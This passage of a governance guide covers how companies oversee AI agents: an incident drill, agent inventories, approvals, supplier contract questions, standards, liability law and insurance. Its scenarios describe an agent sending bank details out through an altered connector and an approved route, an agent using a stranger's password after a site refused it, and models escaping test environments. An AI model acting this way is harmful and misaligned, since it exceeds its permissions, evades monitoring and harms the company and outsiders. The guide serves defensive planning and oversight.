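| 10:00 | Through an altered connector, the agent tries to send bank details to an outside address that the company owns. The proxy blocks it. A second copy leaves through an approved destination. | Nobody yet | – |
| 10:05 | The alert arrives | On-call responder | Acknowledge it within five minutes |
| 10:15 | The exercise leader supplies a transcript that omits the transfer, and a colleague says that it is "only a connector test" | On-call responder | Check the proxy log and find the mismatch |
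| 10:35 | The 30 minutes run out | On-call responder | Have paused the agent without asking permission |
| 10:45 | The agent's token still works | Identity administrator | Revoke it and confirm that every system refuses it |
| 11:00 | Two payments are still in the queue | Payments manager | Cancel them and pay urgent suppliers by hand |
| 11:30 | Nobody has mentioned the second copy | Network engineer | Find it in the outbound records |
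| 12:00 | A supplier's details have left the company | Incident manager | Telephone the supplier, played by a colleague, with the facts so far |
| 14:00 | The finance team wants the agent back | Head of security | Refuse until the connector is gone and a repeat of the attack fails |

An observer should record three intervals: from the first transfer to the alert, from the alert to the pause, and from the pause until the last system refuses the token. If the first is long, the company needs better monitoring. If the second is long because the responder waited for a manager, the company should give responders written authority to pause the agent. The third often depends on one old system that accepts long-lived keys.

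In a second round, the on-call responder should not answer. OpenAI is building a system to end tests automatically if nobody responds to a page. A smaller company could send an unanswered alert to a second person after ten minutes and suspend the agent's credentials after thirty.

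## Governance: approvals, suppliers and the law

A responder can suspend an agent only if the company knows it exists. Lowenstein Sandler, a US law firm, has published twelve questions for organisations that use AI. The first is whether the organisation can identify every AI system in use, including tools that employees or vendors adopted without formal review.

### An inventory with named owners

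OpenAI recommends keeping an inventory of pilot and production agents that records each agent's owner and business purpose, the systems and data it can reach, and the actions it can take. The entry below adds a few fields that help in an emergency. The company and its figures are invented.

| Field | Invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Owner and deputy | Head of accounts payable; payments manager |
| Purpose | Pay approved invoices from suppliers on file |
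| Model, harness and supplier | Exact versions, with the date of the last acceptance test |
| Data and systems in reach | Accounts mailbox, purchase orders, vendor records, payment system |
| Permitted actions | Read invoices; pay up to £5,000 each and £20,000 a day |
| Maximum completed effect | £60,000 sent out over a long weekend |
| Who can stop it | On-call responder, owner, deputy |
| Approval expires | 31 March 2027 |

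The agent's owner should be the person who runs the business process it serves, because that person can weigh a day's lost work against the risk. A team mailbox is a poor substitute, because no particular person has to answer it.

Some departments will set up agents without registering them. The security team can look for these by comparing the inventory with the authorization server's list of tokens, network traffic to model suppliers, and expense claims for AI subscriptions.

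### Approval before an agent gains access

An agent's owner can ask for more access, but someone who doesn't benefit from the agent's output should grant it. Before a company expands what an agent can do, OpenAI wants it to document credible ways the agent could fail or be abused, what can influence the agent's decisions, and which sensitive actions need approval. The request should also state the largest effect the agent can complete now and the largest it could complete after the change, so that larger risks go to more senior people.

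Suppose the finance team wants to raise the invoice agent's daily cap from £20,000 to £50,000. The possible loss over a three-day weekend would rise from £60,000 to £150,000. If company policy requires the finance director's signature for possible losses above £100,000, the director would have to approve the change, even though the agent gains no new tool. The team could also have someone check payments every day, including weekends, which would limit the possible loss to £50,000, less than the current £60,000.

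People will bypass an approval process that takes months. A company can let owners approve small changes themselves, such as read access to another folder of non-sensitive documents, and promise a decision on everything else within a week.

Some changes happen without a request. The company should decide beforehand what the agent may do while its approval is under review:

| Event | Until the review is complete | Who decides |
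|---|---|---|
| New model version | Stay on the old version; if the supplier withdraws it, the agent only drafts | Owner and security team, after acceptance tests |
| Connector gains an action | The new action stays off; other work continues | Connector's owner |
| Incident at the supplier | No actions that are hard to reverse, unless the supplier can rule out an effect on this agent | Security team |
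| Owner leaves | Deputy takes over for two weeks, then the agent stops | Owner's manager |
| Approval expires | Read access only | Owner and security team |

Supplier incidents are the hardest to judge because early statements rarely make clear which customers are affected. One of the two models in the July intrusion was publicly available, so businesses whose agents ran on it had good reason to review those agents' access.

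The owner and the on-call responder should each be able to stop the agent without anyone's consent. If a platform operates the agent, the company also needs a contract that requires the platform to stop it on request, and needs to rehearse a stop to confirm that this works.

### What to tell the board

Directors don't need the whole inventory. A one-page report could cover:

- the five agents with the largest maximum completed effect
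- agents with no owner or an expired approval
- the time it took to stop an agent in the last exercise
- incidents and blocked attempts since the last report
- supplier refusals that the company has accepted, and who accepted them
- losses that insurance would not cover

The board should set the largest loss that any agent may cause before a person has to intervene, because otherwise each department will choose its own limit.

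Directors may also face claims personally if their business fails to manage its AI risks or misleads shareholders about them, according to *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by the UK law firm Stewarts. Florida's attorney general has already sued OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, alongside the company. That case concerns an AI developer, so it is only a weak guide to the risk for directors of companies that just use AI.

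### Questions for suppliers

OpenAI suggests asking vendors for their threat models and past security audits before using their services. The questions below are more specific, and the time limits are suggestions.

| Environment | Question | Evidence that would answer it | Contract term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | How do you find tasks that reward shortcuts, and what do you do with a model that learned from them? | Results from a review of a real training run | Summary of the review with each new model |
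| Training | Who has searched the weights for backdoors? | Tester's report, with methods and model version | Right to each audit report |
| Evaluation | Which tests run with safeguards off, and who has tried to get out of the test environment? | Dated escape tests that include shared services | Notice of escapes, with the same duty on outside testers |
| Evaluation | What did this version do when a task was impossible? | Failure counts, number of runs and harness | Notice of corrections to published results |
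| Deployment | How will we learn that the model, harness or a connector has changed? | Version number in each response; change log | 30 days' notice, with the old version still available |
| Deployment | What do you record about our agent? | Sample export from the pilot | Access within 24 hours; one year's retention |
| Deployment | How fast can you stop our agent and cancel the credentials you store? | Timed rehearsal | Stop on request at any hour |
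| Deployment | Who pays if the agent harms an outsider? | Standard terms; proof of insurance | Indemnity, with a cap that fits the agent's maximum effect |

The incident notice clause needs the most careful drafting. Lowenstein Sandler asks whether a company's agreements with model providers, evaluation vendors and sandbox platforms require notice of incidents that start in a vendor's environment and spread to the company's own. The clause should name a security contact and a phone number, so that notice doesn't end up in a mailbox for public tips, as it did in the Medicare case.

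The clause should also require the supplier to search its records at fixed intervals and preserve them once it suspects an incident, because a deadline that runs from discovery does not limit how long discovery takes. Anthropic would roughly have met a 72-hour deadline for the three incidents it disclosed in July, but the earliest activity dated from April. Lowenstein Sandler points out that the party that caused the harm held the main evidence and reviewed it only after an unrelated event.

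Liability terms often leave the customer with most of the loss. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), by the US law firm Dickinson Wright, describes a major AI provider whose updated terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Outsiders harmed by those mistakes may still sue the provider because they never agreed to the terms, but the customer could have trouble recovering its own losses.

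Even a supplier that accepts liability usually caps it, often at about a year's fees. If the invoice agent's supplier charges £40,000 a year and the agent wrongly pays out £60,000 over a weekend, a cap of one year's fees would leave the company £20,000 short. A claim by a third party could be far larger than that loss.

### When a supplier refuses

Large companies can negotiate some of these terms, but a small business will probably have to accept the supplier's standard contract. It still controls what the agent can do:

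| The supplier refuses | What the buyer can do alone | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Incident notice | Follow public disclosures; give the supplier only short-lived credentials | Incidents that nobody publishes |
| Change notice | Fix the version where possible; rerun a few acceptance tests every day | Changes that those tests miss |
| Audit reports | Treat the trust assumption as false and limit the agent accordingly | Faults inside the supplier's systems |
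| Log access | Record every tool call at the company's own gateway | Events inside the supplier's harness |
| Liability | Lower the payment caps; buy insurance | Losses above the policy's limit |

A company that runs the harness itself gets more of the logs and control over changes to the harness, but it also takes on more work. Some buyers also have legal leverage, because the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires banks and other financial firms to include audit rights, incident assistance and exit arrangements in contracts for technology that supports critical functions. A supplier that wants those customers has to offer these terms, and other buyers can ask for the same ones.

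If the company goes ahead despite a refusal, a named executive should sign an exception with an expiry date. If the company could not tolerate the remaining loss, it should limit the agent to drafting or choose another supplier.

### What the standards require

A supplier may offer a certificate instead of answering questions. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities and procedures. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, also from 2023, is voluntary guidance with four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Both predate the current generation of agents. AIUC-1 is a newer standard specifically for agents. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which also works on insurance for agents.

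| Standard | What it asks for | Who checks | What a buyer still has to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Risk and impact assessments, assigned roles, internal audits, management review; a list of controls, with reasons for any the organisation leaves out | Certification body | Does the certificate cover this product, and which controls did the supplier leave out? |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Among other things, an inventory of AI systems, supplier risk management and a way to deactivate a system | Nobody; there is no certificate | What did the supplier actually do? |
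| NIST's work on agents | Distinct identities, minimal and temporary access, records the agent can't alter | Nobody yet | Which of the ten principles does the supplier follow? |
| AIUC-1 | Safeguards for data, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society, plus repeated tests of the agent | Independent auditor and testers | Did the tests use the same version, tools and permissions? |

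AIUC-1 comes closest to testing the agent the buyer will use. ISO/IEC 42001 provides better evidence that somebody at the supplier is responsible for AI risks and reviews them, but a supplier with a well-run management system can still approve a badly configured agent.

No published study is known to show that any of these standards reduces incidents. A convincing study would also need a lot of companies. If a share *p*₁ of uncertified companies has a serious agent incident each year, compared with *p*₂ of certified ones, a study with the usual settings (5% significance, 80% power) needs about this many companies in each group:

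7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

If certification halved the rate from 2% to 1%, the study would need about 2,300 companies in each group. It would also have to account for careful companies being more likely to seek a certificate.

Insurers could eventually supply better evidence, since they lose money when they misjudge a risk. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that insurers often base AI policies on simulated tests of how likely errors are, which amounts to an audit of the technology. Claims data could later show whether those tests predict losses. For now, a certificate can reduce the number of questions a buyer needs to ask a supplier, but it doesn't justify giving the agent more access.

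### The law in December 2026

Most of the new AI safety law applies to the companies that develop the largest models. Their customers have fewer duties, which depend mainly on what they use AI for.

| Law or commitment | Whom it binds | Main duties that matter here | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Model providers | Technical documentation; for the riskiest models, also evaluation, cyber security and reports of serious incidents | In force since August 2025 |
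| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Providers, and deployers in areas such as recruitment and credit | For deployers: human oversight, monitoring, log retention and incident reports | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, with more duties for the largest | Published safety framework; reports of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
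| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Published safety measures; incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois Human Rights Act, as amended | Employers | No discriminatory use of AI in hiring and other job decisions; notice to workers | In force since January 2026 |
| White House accord | Six technology companies | Internal controls, an outside auditor, a board committee | Voluntary |

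An agent that ranks job applicants would generally count as a high-risk use under the EU AI Act, and would also fall under the Illinois law if it helped make decisions about jobs there. An agent that pays invoices would not normally count as high-risk under the EU Act. Data protection, financial and employment law apply as well, whether or not a company uses AI.

SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, which buyers can compare with a supplier's answers. The law's incident reports are a less dependable warning, because its definition of a critical safety incident centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk, and may not cover an agent that breaks into a company and copies its files.

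The September accord gives customers no enforceable rights. The White House calls the pledge "morally binding", but Senator Richard Blumenthal dismissed it, saying companies could simply stop being morally bound (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). A customer can ask a signatory for its outside auditor's findings and make access to them a term of the contract, which a court can enforce.

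Companies shouldn't assume that the federal government has cancelled state AI laws. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge those laws, and the Federal Trade Commission has proposed a statement saying that federal rules override some of them. Neither is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes. But states can change their own laws, as Colorado did in May when it replaced its 2024 AI act with a version based mainly on notices.

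The leading bill in the House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act, originally barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. A proposed rewrite would let stricter state laws stand. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the bill covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and that the full text of the rewrite is not yet public.

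*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will take control of both chambers of Congress in January and that incident disclosure is on their oversight agenda. The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law at the start of December (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

### If the agent breaks into another company

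Suppose a vendor's website refuses to give the invoice agent a document, and the agent logs in with somebody else's password that it found online. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, allows victims to sue. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a law firm's summary, the vendor would have to show that the defendant:

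1. intentionally accessed a computer
2. did so without authorisation, or beyond it
3. obtained information
4. did this on a computer that the act protects
5. caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year

The last four would probably be easy to establish, since an investigation alone can cost $5,000. Intent would be harder, because the company asked for an invoice and no person decided to break in. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) describes a general consensus that, for this reason, the laboratories' incidents are unlikely to violate the act. In the UK, the basic offence under the Computer Misuse Act also requires the person to know that the access is unauthorised.

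On 4 August, a US appeals court found that Amazon was unlikely to win its case against Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Perplexity makes a web browser with a built-in agent, and customers told the agent to shop on Amazon, which had not authorised Perplexity's access. The court found that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. Perplexity's servers received screenshots from the customer's computer and sent back instructions, but did not contact Amazon directly.

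The ruling may help suppliers more than their business customers. A company that gives an agent its task could count as the "user" who accesses the other system, and an agent running on the company's own server contacts that system directly. But Amazon's customers had asked the agent to use their own accounts, while nobody asked the invoice agent to use a stranger's password. The court decided only whether to block Perplexity while the case continues. It left open contract and negligence claims, and said a more autonomous agent might lead to a different result.

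Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) argues that a company that deliberately disables safeguards while leaving a network connection open could be liable under the CFAA's recklessness provision. But recklessness concerns only the damage that follows access. The provision still requires the access itself to be intentional, which remains the main obstacle to liability.

Criminal charges seem even less likely. FBI Director Kash Patel has suggested that the bureau would focus on people who create models in order to commit crimes, according to the Los Angeles Times article *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026).

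Negligence is a more promising claim for a victim because it doesn't require intent. The victim would have to show that the company failed to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. The Indian Express' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* notes that foreseeability becomes easier to argue as incidents become more common. It adds that a victim might sue the developer, the deploying company or both, and that the defendants could then sue each other.

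In a lawsuit, a threat model that lists the risk could help the company show reasonable care if the company built the control, or help the victim if nobody acted. Leaving the risk out is also unsafe, because after the incidents of 2026 a court could find that the company should have known about it.

A company is unlikely to escape liability by blaming its software. Dickinson Wright says that US law generally treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it, and that a contract made by an electronic agent can bind a company even if no person reviewed it. The invoice agent's unauthorised subscription renewal might therefore be valid. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for incorrect information its chatbot gave a customer.

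Dickinson Wright describes two suits against OpenAI that may clarify the legal position of developers, but neither directly tests the liability of a company that deploys someone else's agent. A nonprofit has sued under California's computer crime and unfair competition laws, and Florida has sued to restrict how OpenAI develops and advertises its products.

Congress could further clarify who is liable when an agent causes harm. The proposed AI Agent Accountability Act would apply parts of the CFAA to operators that knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. It would also hold developers liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and they failed to take reasonable precautions. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes another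 proposal, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

Until a court or legislature decides who is liable, a company should plan to pay for the harm its agent causes and recover what it can from the supplier later. It could turn out to owe less, but its contract with the supplier may let it recover little.

### Insurance

Insurance protects a company attacked by somebody else's agent better than it protects the company that runs the agent. Stewarts explains that typical cyber policies cover unauthorised access whether the attacker is a person or software. The operator's cyber policy doesn't automatically cover its agent's attacks on others. Professional liability cover generally requires a wrongful act by the operator, such as failing to take reasonable steps to contain the agent. Policies also often exclude intentional acts, and it is unsettled whether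 an agent's apparently deliberate attack would count as an intentional act by the company.

How an insurance policy groups losses can matter as much as its limit. Suppose an agent without a daily cap makes 60 unauthorised payments of £5,000, and the company bears the first £25,000 of each insured event. If the 60 payments count as one event, the insurer pays £275,000. If each counts separately, every loss is below £25,000 and the insurer pays nothing.

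Insurers are also adding AI exclusions. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, has three endorsements that remove generative AI claims from general liability cover. They concern bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, so they may make little difference to a claim for stolen data, which general liability policies often don't cover anyway. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* predicts that similar exclusions will spread to directors' and professional liability policies.

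A broad exclusion could do more harm. Stewarts warns about wording that removes cover whenever AI plays any part in causing a loss. Almost any claim could then lead to a dispute, because so much business software now includes AI. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh earns money by arranging cover, but policyholders also benefit from clear wording.

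Some insurers now sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re offers up to $50 million for errors by AI models, according to Hindustan Times. Cowbell plans to offer small and medium-sized US businesses a policy, starting on 1 January 2027, that covers agents that exceed their authority, act without a required approval or expose data, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. The policy is too new to have a record of paying claims.

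Before its next insurance renewal, a company should give its broker two scenarios: its agent pays the wrong people, and its agent breaks into another company. For each, it should ask the insurer to confirm in writing which policy would cover the loss, how many events it would count and which exclusions apply. The company should also make sure that its application form matches its agent inventory, because an insurer may contest a claim involving an agent the company did not disclose.
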